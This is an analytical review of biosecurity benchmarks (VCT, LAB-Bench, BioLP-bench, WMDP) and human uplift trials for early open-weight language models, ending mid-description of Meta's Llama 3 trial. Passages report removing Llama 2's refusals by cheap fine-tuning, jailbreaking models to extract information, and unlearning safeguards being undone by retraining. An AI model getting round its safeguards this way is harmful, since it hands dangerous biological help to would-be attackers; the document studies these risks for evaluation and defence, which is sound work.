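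DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, is the only early open model with a published score. eWeek lists it at 38.6%, between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but doesn't say which questions each model answered. SecureBio confirms that o3's 43.8% is for the whole test. R1's score is probably for the text-only questions, though this is unclear. There are 101 of them, and 39 correct answers would give 38.6%. They make up 31.4% of the test, so R1 could have scored 38.6% on the whole test only by answering some image questions correctly without seeing the images.

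The arithmetic is suggestive but not conclusive, because some image questions may be answerable from their text and the published scores may be averages over several runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33.6%, for example, does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 322.

If R1 did answer only the text questions, its score cannot be compared with o3's 43.8% or the experts' 22.1%, because both come from the test with images. The closest human figure comes from a later version of the test, released in July 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% on that version's 107 text-only questions. R1's margin of error on 101 questions would be about 9.5 points either way, and even the low end of that range, about 29%, is above the experts' 21.1%. R1 therefore plausibly outperformed the average virologist on written troubleshooting questions, but nobody has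 published a comparison on the same questions.

The timing would also fit. R1 came out eleven months after Gemini 1.5 Pro, close to the thirteen-month delay behind GPT-4 on WMDP.

The evidence for models before R1 is only indirect. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Lenni Justen's summary of his 2025 study, covers 27 models released over about three years. In that time the top score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled, reaching about twice the experts' score with o3. The best model at the start must therefore have scored at most about half as well as the experts. Llama 2 was weaker than the leading closed models of its time and is unlikely to have done better. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 27.3% (± 7.4 points) on the text-only questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. It would be surprising if Llama 3,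 released a year earlier, had scored much higher.

That assessment also shows how easy it is to confuse the two question sets. It lists a human score of 22.0% next to the models' text-only results but doesn't specify which questions the humans answered. It gives the human score a margin of error of zero.

### What did LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench find?

Two tests from 2024 are closer in time to the early open models. One is LAB-Bench, released that July by FutureHouse, a non-profit that aims to automate scientific research. Its 2,457 multiple-choice questions fall into eight broad categories and cover research tasks such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure or working with DNA sequences.

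The category closest to troubleshooting is ProtocolQA. The test-taker reads a published laboratory protocol in which a step has been changed or removed, along with a description of the disappointing result, then chooses the correction that would fix it. Human experts averaged 79%, according to AI Frontiers.

The LAB-Bench paper, by Laurent and colleagues (2024), included one early open-weight model, Llama 3 70B. We found no figures for its scores, but Rodriques (2024) writes in FutureHouse's announcement of the test that every model fell far short of the humans on every task. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which narrowly beat them at reading tables when the scoring counted only the questions it chose to answer. Llama 3 70B was therefore well below the human experts on ProtocolQA three months after its release, even though it had matched GPT-4 on WMDP.

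The human participants could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. This explains part of the gap on tasks such as looking up a database entry. It matters less for ProtocolQA, because the question already contains the protocol. Most models still scored well below the humans on that test.

BioLP-bench, which Ivanov created in 2024, also involves finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but test-takers answer in their own words instead of choosing from options. Each protocol contains an error that would make the experiment fail, along with harmless changes added as distractions. Test-takers have to identify the serious error, and a language model marks their answers. The protocols cover eleven techniques, including growing cells and sequencing DNA. Human test-takers averaged 38%.

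The table brings together the human scores and those of models from the period, with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini of April 2025 for comparison.

| Test | Human experts | Closed models | Open-weight models released before February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, all 322 questions | 22.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 26.9%, (October 2024) 33.6%; o3 43.8% | not found |
| VCT, 101 text-only questions | not found | not found | DeepSeek-R1 38.6% (question set inferred) |
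| ProtocolQA | 79% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 48%; GPT-4o 53%; o3 78% | Llama 3 70B far below humans, no figure found |
| BioLP-bench | 38% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 7.1%; GPT-4o 17%; o4-mini 34% | not found |

In mid-2024, the leading closed models were far behind human experts at spotting errors in protocols. But OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September, scored 81% on ProtocolQA and 36% on BioLP-bench, about level with the experts on both.

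Open-weight models took longer to match the experts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives BioLP-bench scores of 15.9% for Llama 4 Maverick and 25.0% for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Since both were well short of the experts' 38%, the earlier Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral almost certainly were too. DeepSeek-R1 is harder to place because it is a reasoning model, like o1-preview, and we found no BioLP-bench score for it.

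The gap between two models can also differ between the two tests. Ivanov notes that GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close together on ProtocolQA, at 53% and 48%, but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude on BioLP-bench. He concludes that the tests may not measure what their makers think they do. Guessing does not explain the difference. If ProtocolQA had four options per question, correcting for guessing would give 37% and 31%, which is still a modest gap. Although some of the difference could be chance, since a test of about 80 questions, the number in Meta's assessment, cannot reliably distinguish models five points apart, a model's score on one troubleshooting test is still a poor guide to its score on another.

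### What does "outperforms experts" mean?

AI Frontiers argues that the VCT is a reasonable proxy for useful skill in virology, and that several models now outperform most experts at troubleshooting practical work. These models did choose the right answers on the VCT more often than specialists did, but how strongly this supports the argument depends on how the experts took the test.

The all-or-nothing marking makes the gap look larger than it is. Suppose that each question has five statements and that a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, so that the chance of getting the whole question right is q⁵. The experts' score of 22.1% then corresponds to q = 0.74, or roughly three statements in four, and o3's score of 43.8% to q = 0.85, or about five in six. o3's advantage is real, but much smaller than "twice the experts' score" suggests. The experts'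 low score also does not mean that virologists misdiagnose four out of five problems in their own laboratories.

The baseline rules also barred the experts from consulting colleagues, as they normally would. The VCT team describes troubleshooting as a social activity, in which a researcher shows colleagues pictures and notebook pages and asks several of them what to try next. The answer key, by contrast, reflects what a few virologists agreed on after review and editing. SecureBio interprets the results to mean that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying the consensus of their field, while models are good at it because they have learned from the writings of many specialists. On this view, o3 outperformed individual virologists working alone. It is unknown whether it would outperform three virologists discussing the problem together.

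The choice of questions may also have helped the models a little. The team removed questions that people could answer with a web search, but SecureBio does not describe removing questions that models found easy. The answer key may also contain errors. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with it, and Ho and Berg say that some questions are so specialised that they reach the limits of expert agreement. But Ho and Berg think it implausible, given the careful review, that anything like half of the answers are wrong. Errors in the key might affect the ranking of two similar models but are unlikely to account for o3's lead over the experts.

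Small samples also make the comparison less reliable, though they probably do not favour the models. If an expert's true rate is 22% and they answer only ten questions, their score has a standard error of 13 points, so some experts will beat a better model by luck. In an April 2026 assessment, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than every expert. On another SecureBio test, the only expert who beat the model had answered just two questions.

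The "experts" who provided the BioLP-bench baseline were graduate students, because money was short, while LAB-Bench used PhD-level scientists, so the 38% and 79% are hard to compare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, therefore calls on developers to state the number of participants, how they were recruited, and their specialities and qualifications.

Human baselines also depend on how motivated the participants are. LAB-Bench includes 41 long problems on planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, each of which should take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. Rodriques admits that the human participants often did not think these were worth their time, so the baseline may be unreasonably low. Justen's summary lists this category among those where the top models now exceed the experts, but this claim needs more caution than the VCT result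 because it may partly reflect unfinished work by the humans.

A different choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions based on 52 protocols that scientists with PhDs had used in their own laboratories. The protocols are not available online, and the scientists substantially altered any that came from publications. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other experts and compared the models with the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, instead of the average. Every model it tested scored below that threshold. If the VCT team had also used the 80th percentile, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would all have counted as below expert level. The 80th percentile of 12 people is imprecise, however, because it depends on the scores of two or three of them.

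### Does answering set questions resemble the work?

SecureBio argues that the VCT closely resembles one part of a virologist's work, asking an experienced colleague for advice. The claim is fair, because a good answer about why an experiment failed is useful in a laboratory, and giving one used to require years of training. After the test, SecureBio asked some of the experts whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, though none used language models in their work at the time.

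The resemblance is weaker for the other tests. Ho and Berg doubt that the artificial errors in ProtocolQA are like those that occur in practice, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, but note that none of these question sets tests manual skill, the part of tacit knowledge that people learn by doing.

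Making a test slightly more realistic can lower scores considerably. *LABBench2* (2026) presents a successor to LAB-Bench in which models have to write their own answers and often find the relevant material in files or databases. Leading models' accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on the original test. The new questions may also be harder in other ways, so the drop does not measure the effect of realism alone. Still, it suggests that the multiple-choice versions overstated how capable the models would be with a researcher's actual materials.

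The VCT questions all come from experts who already know what to ask. A virologist notices which detail of a failed experiment matters, describes it in the correct technical terms and omits the rest. A novice may be unable to do any of this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) makes this criticism of both the VCT and LAB-Bench, because people often take the scores as predictions of how much a model would help a beginner. SecureBio accepts part of the objection but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where expert advice is needed. A test with expert-written questions cannot settle that disagreement.

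## Do the scores measure hazardous knowledge, or general ability and test-taking?

A model that answers most of the WMDP biology questions correctly may have learned the virology behind them. But a generally capable model could get the same score without it, because it can often work out unfamiliar answers from broad scientific knowledge. A model can also sometimes pick the right answer from the wording of the four options alone.

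These explanations predict different things. If general ability produces the scores, models should rank on WMDP much as they do on tests of mathematics and common sense. If shortcuts in the format produce them, models should do well even when researchers hide the question. If specific knowledge produces them, a model that has never read about the subject should score low, however capable it is otherwise. Experiments suggest that all three contribute to the scores.

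### Do WMDP scores follow general ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on WMDP and many other safety tests follow scores on ordinary tests of general ability. They did this to detect "safetywashing", their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had also led the work on WMDP.

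1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of common sense, reading, logic, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. The results form a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights w that spreads the models out as much as possible when the 12 scores are added together. The capability score of model i is then cᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂.
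4. They ranked the models by capability score and by safety test result, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

The capability score captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 tests, so a single number preserves most of the differences between the models. A model that is good at school mathematics tends to be good at reading comprehension too.

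Five early open models illustrate the last step. Their capability scores, each followed by the WMDP biology score from the table of early models above, are 4.85 and 77.3% for Mixtral 8x22B, 4.58 and 80.0% for Llama 3 70B, 1.10 and 72.9% for Llama 3 8B, −1.86 and 55.0% for Llama 2 7B, and −7.56 and 43.1% for the smallest Qwen1.5. The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two models, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

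Across all 26 chat models, Ren and colleagues report correlations between general capability and WMDP scores of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. The correlations are negative because the team scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model, which turned high accuracy on WMDP into a low score. In terms of accuracy, the correlations are +0.875, +0.811 and +0.860, so more capable models tend to answer more of the hazardous questions correctly.

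These are high correlations. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.815. In the same study, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlated at 0.777 with the capability score, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, at 0.888. By this measure, WMDP-Bio resembles a general test of knowledge or reading. The amount of computation used in training predicts the biology ranking even better, with a correlation of 0.911 across the models for which the team could estimate it.

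The differences between the three subjects' correlations mean little. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for the biology correlation runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.94, which easily includes the other two. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 12 ordinary tests include some biology and medicine, which may raise the biology correlation slightly.

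A wide range of model sizes also makes a high correlation easier to get. The models range from half a billion parameters to about 140 billion, and almost any test of knowledge would rank the smallest and largest in the same order. The correlation is much less informative about Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 110B and Mixtral 8x22B, whose biology scores are within three points of one another.

The correlation also has two possible causes. General ability may help a model work out the answers, or models that learn more from their training text may learn more about everything, including virology. Ren and colleagues favour an explanation close to the second, concluding that a model's potential for weaponisation rises with its overall capability. They found that WMDP accuracy rises with capability, but they did not test weaponisation, and a correlation cannot show how a model arrives at its answers.

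### How well can a model do without the question?

Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The longest option is probably correct so often because question writers add qualifications to make the right answer strictly true and spend less effort on the wrong ones.

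The rule requires no biology, yet it scores higher than the smallest Qwen1.5, so that model's score is weak evidence that it had learned any of the biology in the test, even though the score is well above chance. The usual correction for guessing can also overstate what a model knows. Llama 2 7B's score of 55.0% implies that it knew 40% of the answers if a model with no knowledge would score 25%, but only 17% if such a model would score 46%. Nobody has shown that Llama 2 used answer length, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

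O'Brien and colleagues gave three newer open-weight models the four answer options without the question, to find the questions that models can answer by shortcut. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain this, at least for Llama 3.3, because Meta gives that model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared.

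All three models got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. If their results had been independent, they would have all answered only about 179 correctly (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so they were evidently responding to the same clues. The team removed these 405 questions, leaving 868 for a stricter version of the test.

They also built a version without options. The software presents the question and calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation, using the average log-probability per token:

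s(answer) = (1/L) · Σ log p(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and dividing by it stops short answers from scoring higher merely because they contain fewer tokens. The answer with the highest s counts as the model's choice, so random guessing still scores 25%. The model is never shown the options together, so it cannot compare them. The team removed 197 questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those that include "all of the above", which left 1,076.

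The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six open-weight models on each version.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept | 1,076 without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B, chat | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, chat | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
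| Gemma-3 4B, chat | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B, base | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |

The first row gives a WMDP-Bio score for Llama 3.1, which is missing from the table of early models above. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.4%, level with Llama 3 8B.

Removing the 405 questions lowers every model's score by 8 to 10 points. This is a rough estimate of how much shortcuts add to an ordinary WMDP-Bio score, and it could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 405 questions may be easy for other reasons. Even without seeing the question, a model can sometimes use knowledge of biology to rule out three of the options as false statements. Removing such questions makes the remaining test harder as well as less open to shortcuts.

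However, the 868 questions may still contain some clues to their answers. Based on the published percentages, the three models answered 34%, 29% and 27% of them correctly when shown only the options. This is close to chance, but the team used these same models to choose the questions, so a different model might find clues that these three missed.

Scores fall much further when the answer options are removed, by 20 to 26 points. Llama 3.1 8B drops from 72.4% to 46.3%, or from 63% to 28% after correction for guessing. Shortcuts probably don't account for the whole drop, because answering without options is also harder for a model that has the knowledge. The model can assign a lower probability to a correct answer in unusual wording than to a false one in familiar wording, and a student who half remembers a fact also does better with a list to choose from.

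The ranking of similar models can also change. Llama 3.1 8B leads Tulu-3 8B by 2.8 points on the full test and trails it by 3.5 points without answer options, though either gap could be due to chance. The team did not run these versions of the test on Llama 2, Mixtral or Qwen, so it is unknown how much their scores would drop. The results for Llama 3.1 suggest that they would lose a substantial part.

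### What happens when the training text leaves the subject out?

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the most direct test of specific knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, identical except that some were trained without text about dual-use biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra scientific papers and exam-style material.

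The team filtered the training text using a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers related to the WMDP-Bio questions. The strong filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the final portion. The weak filter did the same to the main text, but in the final portion a second program checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The models with filtered data were trained on slightly more of the remaining text to keep the total the same.

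The table compares the resulting models. MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Training text | WMDP-Bio, all | WMDP-Bio, 868 kept | WMDP-Bio, no options | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

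Filtering lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 12 to 13 points, about the same as the gap between the largest and smallest Llama 2 models. General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. When the questions didn't list answer options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Two other combinations of the filters gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on a single training run.

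The filtered and unfiltered models scored about the same on general tests but very differently on WMDP-Bio. Part of the WMDP-Bio score must therefore come from training on text about the subject, not from general ability alone.

The finding is compatible with the correlations that Ren and colleagues report. Developers train ordinary models on much the same public text, including virology, so more capable models learn more virology and the two kinds of score rise together. Among such models, a WMDP score adds little to a general exam score. WMDP becomes informative when a developer has removed a subject it covers from the training text, because general tests would miss the difference.

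The unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance on the full test, and filtering removed 42% to 46% of that margin. The rest must come from general biology, reasoning, shortcuts or relevant text that the filters missed. These proportions apply only to a small, weak model, which the team trained just far enough to pass 50% on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3 70B scored 80%, and nobody has published the same experiment on a model that strong.

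Lack of practice with exam-style questions, which the filters may also have removed, does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. The team checked this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained terms from the list. Both models improved by about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at just under 10 points.

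A stronger objection is that the filters removed much more than hazardous material. In the team's checks, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents on the target subject, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. The rest included ordinary biology and medicine. The models therefore lacked knowledge of virology and neighbouring fields, of which hazardous knowledge is only a part. But more selective filtering had nearly the same effect. A further model, for which the second program reviewed flagged documents throughout training, still scored only 35.3% on the 868 questions and 25.7% without options.

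Li and colleagues had already lowered WMDP scores without much loss of general ability, by unlearning instead of filtering. Their original method cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions also fell, from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is below chance. This kind of unlearning disrupts how a model processes a whole subject, so it provides weaker evidence of where the original score came from than training without the text does.

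The two approaches also respond differently to further training. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a method similar to unlearning, to their unfiltered model and then trained it on unrelated Wikipedia text. The suppression quickly wore off, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The same training left the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores unchanged, which suggests they had never learned the material.

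A failed experiment gives further evidence of shortcuts. The team tried to reduce filtered models' knowledge further by adding false biology to their training text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the papers, changing names, numbers and technical terms in one version and replacing much of the content with garbled school biology in another. The new text often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores, even though false statements should not teach a model true answers. The team suspects that training on text that resembled biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting, since the milder version was meant to keep common knowledge.

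### Can a model use information it never learned?

A model with a low WMDP score may still be able to work with the missing information when given it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Models saw only the question in the closed-book condition, and also saw the abstract, which contained the answer, in the open-book condition.

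Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well in the open-book condition. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a technical passage and find the relevant point. WMDP questions come with no passage, so they mostly measure the facts a model learned in training. A filtered model could make up for many of its missing facts if it were connected to a search engine or to a folder of papers its user had collected.

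The team points out that this may not help an attacker much, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. This argument is strongest when the answer is in a short abstract. A beginner facing a long technical paper might still gain from having a model explain it, and the open-book test involved no people. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but further training on biology papers undid this protection.

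*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

### Does WMDP predict knowledge of more dangerous material?

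Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from the public WMDP benchmark as too sensitive. To check whether models that know the public material also know the withheld material, they tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on these questions before and after unlearning. Both times, each model's accuracy was similar on the withheld and public questions, and the team concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

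The check does show that the withheld questions were not much harder for these models than the public ones. If the models had learned only the milder material, they should have scored clearly lower on the withheld set. The check also shows that unlearning extends to questions outside the published test.

But the check covers only two models, and 122 questions give imprecise scores. At 76% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 points either way, so scores described as "similar" could still reflect a substantial difference in true accuracy. The two sets also share a format and a writing process. If the correct option tends to be the longest in both, a model that favors long options will score about the same on both, as would a model with broad general ability. The check therefore cannot separate the three explanations, because similar scores would be expected under each.

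Li and colleagues also cite the check as evidence that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. That claim goes further than the experiment supports, because the models only chose answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Had the models already read the source papers?

Li and colleagues warn that their writers took many of the biology questions from open-access papers, which were probably in the models' training data. A model that has memorised the relevant sentence may do as well on a question as one that understands the biology. Its score would overstate how well it could handle a new problem, such as an experiment that fails in a way no paper describes. Memorised facts can still help someone who lacks them, so this overlap weakens a score more as evidence of understanding than as evidence of knowledge.

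The filtering experiment does not resolve this problem, because the list of terms was based on papers that included the question writers' sources. The unfiltered model may have scored higher because it had learned virology, or because it had read those sources. One result suggests that reading the sources was not the whole explanation. O'Brien and colleagues later trained the filtered models twice through about 24,000 papers from the same collection and found that they were slow to acquire the missing knowledge. If memorising the sources were enough, the filtered models should have caught up quickly.

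Li and colleagues suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends. This would better separate memory from understanding, but the questions would need replacing as new models appeared.

The WMDP questions and answers have been public since March 2024, so the training data of later models may include them. This is unlikely for Llama 2, Yi-34B, Mixtral 8x7B and the first Qwen1.5 models, which came out earlier, but more plausible for models from late 2024, such as Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. A high WMDP score for either would need a check for leaked questions before it could be compared with the earlier models' scores.

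## What did trials with people find when these models were new?

Between October 2023 and July 2024, four teams published studies in which people used language models of the period to plan a biological or chemical attack, or to look for information that could help with one. Three included a comparison group that had only the internet, and none of the three found a statistically significant gain from the model. The groups were small, though, so the trials could have missed gains large enough to matter.

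### Removing the refusals from Llama 2

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B three months after Meta released it (*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, 2023). They invited 17 people from the Boston area to a hackathon at MIT. The participants ranged from people who knew no biology to graduate students in synthetic biology, and none specialised in virology. Their task was to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus that scientists had already reconstructed. The team chose a virus that would probably not spread today because most people have some immunity to it.

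Participants put their questions to two versions of the model side by side and could also search the web. One was Meta's own chat version. An outside developer had trained the other to answer everything, for about $200, and the team then trained it further on virology papers for about $20. Participants were supposed to state their pretended malicious purpose openly, so that Meta's version would refuse them as a well-guarded future model would. Eleven of the 17 participants did so throughout.

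The standard version almost always refused these requests, while the altered version almost always tried to help. The team measured progress by checking the participants' chat logs against a private list of the key information needed for several routes to the virus. Nobody gathered everything needed for any route in the one to three hours they had, although one person came very close. Several participants concluded that a person with suitable laboratory skills could obtain the virus. The model also invented references and facts, which wasted a good deal of the participants' time.

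When Gopal and colleagues questioned the altered model themselves, it supplied every item that the participants had missed. They could complete the easiest route in about 30 minutes by ignoring its errors, but they already knew the answers, and a novice would not know which errors to ignore. The extra training on virology papers made no appreciable difference. The standard version contained the same information but provided it only after laborious jailbreaking, so the two versions differed in how readily they answered.

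The study therefore shows how cheaply a user can remove an open-weight model's refusals. It does not measure uplift, because every participant had the model. It estimates p₁, the success rate with the model, but not p₀, the rate without it. p₁ was zero on the strictest measure, obtaining complete information, so a group with only the internet could not have done worse on that measure. Such a group might still have made less progress along the routes.

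One of the team's colleagues at SecureBio raised this objection within days in a personal blog post, *Public Weights?* (2023). The author accepted the paper's claim that publishing weights lets people strip out safeguards, but wanted a control group without a language model to test its claim that a stripped model already helps people towards causing a pandemic. The author guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, while a prediction market put the chance of that at 17%. Even a trial with a control group would leave out some of an attacker's other options, such as textbooks, a biology course or a paid expert.

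Gopal and colleagues anticipated this point and reply that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argue that a model helps people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, because it explains difficult material and gathers it in one place, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. They add that their main concern is future models, which they say will make fewer mistakes. This is a reasonable account of why models might matter, but showing that a model saves time or effort also requires a comparison with people working without one, which the hackathon could not provide.

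### Adding an internet-only group

Two trials published in January 2024 included a control group without a language model. In the first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), RAND organised 12 teams of three researchers. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Each team played a malicious group in one of four fictional scenarios and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan. In each scenario, one randomly chosen team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which RAND identified only as LLM A and LLM B.

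Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1, for completely unworkable, to 9, for flawless. They scored the plans separately at first, then discussed their disagreements and scored them again. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological score B and its operational score O:

viability = √(B × O)

The viability score penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability score of 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.9.

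The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model 3.30, and no plan was good enough to carry out. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams and those with LLM B 0.56 points below, but neither difference was significant.

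Refusals explain part of this result. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to searching the web. LLM B refused less often, but its users spent time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. The trial may therefore understate what the same models could do without safeguards.

RAND added a team skilled at jailbreaking to explore this, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest in the trial. Only four experts scored that plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs and the team's account also suggest that its strong biology came from careful reading of published papers, not from the model. Two other teams had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Both used a model and scored 2.12 and 1.25. No similar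 team worked without one, so the trial cannot show whether the model helped beginners.

The second trial, described in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly instead of refusing.

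Each participant worked alone on five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. The tasks followed the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to release. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking schemes. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which had been written with a model's help. The accuracy score measured whether an answer included all the key steps, and the completeness score measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out. Someone who missed an early step earned nothing for the later steps that depended on it.

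| Outcome, on a 10-point scale | Average gain with GPT-4, experts | Average gain with GPT-4, students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift in accuracy. It cautioned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect longer answers, since models include details that people reading web pages would leave out. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

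The experts' larger gain may have come from asking better questions or from using the version without refusals. Expertise and model version varied together in the trial, so its results cannot separate the two explanations. The expert result is closer to the case of open-weight models in one respect, because anyone can remove the refusals from such models, but most people who worry about novices would look to the student result.

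The trial also bears on the reply by Gopal and colleagues. If models help mainly by making work easier, people with GPT-4 should have finished sooner or found the tasks less difficult. OpenAI found no evidence that they finished sooner and no significant difference in how difficult they rated the tasks. It also found from participants' search histories that detailed protocols were easier to find online than it had expected. Because GPT-4 is stronger than Llama 2, these results are evidence against Llama 2 saving people much effort. But each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, and a model might save more time on a project lasting months. GPT-4 might also have been more useful with browsing and data analysis, which OpenAI switched off.

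Other evidence from the period is more limited. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a survey of the early studies, lists a 2023 exercise with 9 to 12 people, mostly undergraduates, that suggested potential for uplift but had no internet comparison. It also notes that Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its closed model Claude 3 without giving full details of the method or of statistical significance. The survey says that both trials with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND's estimate was a slight decrease.

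### Meta's trial of Llama 3 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the technical paper that accompanied the July 2024 release, describes the most direct test of an early open-weight model. Meta tested whether Llama 3 could meaningfully improve people's ability to plan a chemical or biological attack beyond what they could do using the internet.

1. Meta recruited people with relevant scientific or operational experience and put them in teams of two. Some teams consisted of two low-skill members, with no formal training, and others of two moderate-skill members, with some training and practical experience.
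2. Each team worked either in a control condition, with only the internet, or in a model condition, with the internet and Llama 3. Meta tested both the 70-billion-parameter and the 405-billion-parameter models.
3. The teams had six hours to write a fictional operational plan for a biological or a chemical attack. The plan had to cover acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery, and to deal with restricted materials, laboratory protocols and secrecy.
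4. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored every plan at each of the four stages for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success.
5. The experts went through a structured process to reduce bias and disagreement, as at RAND, and Meta combined the scores for the stages into one overall score per plan.

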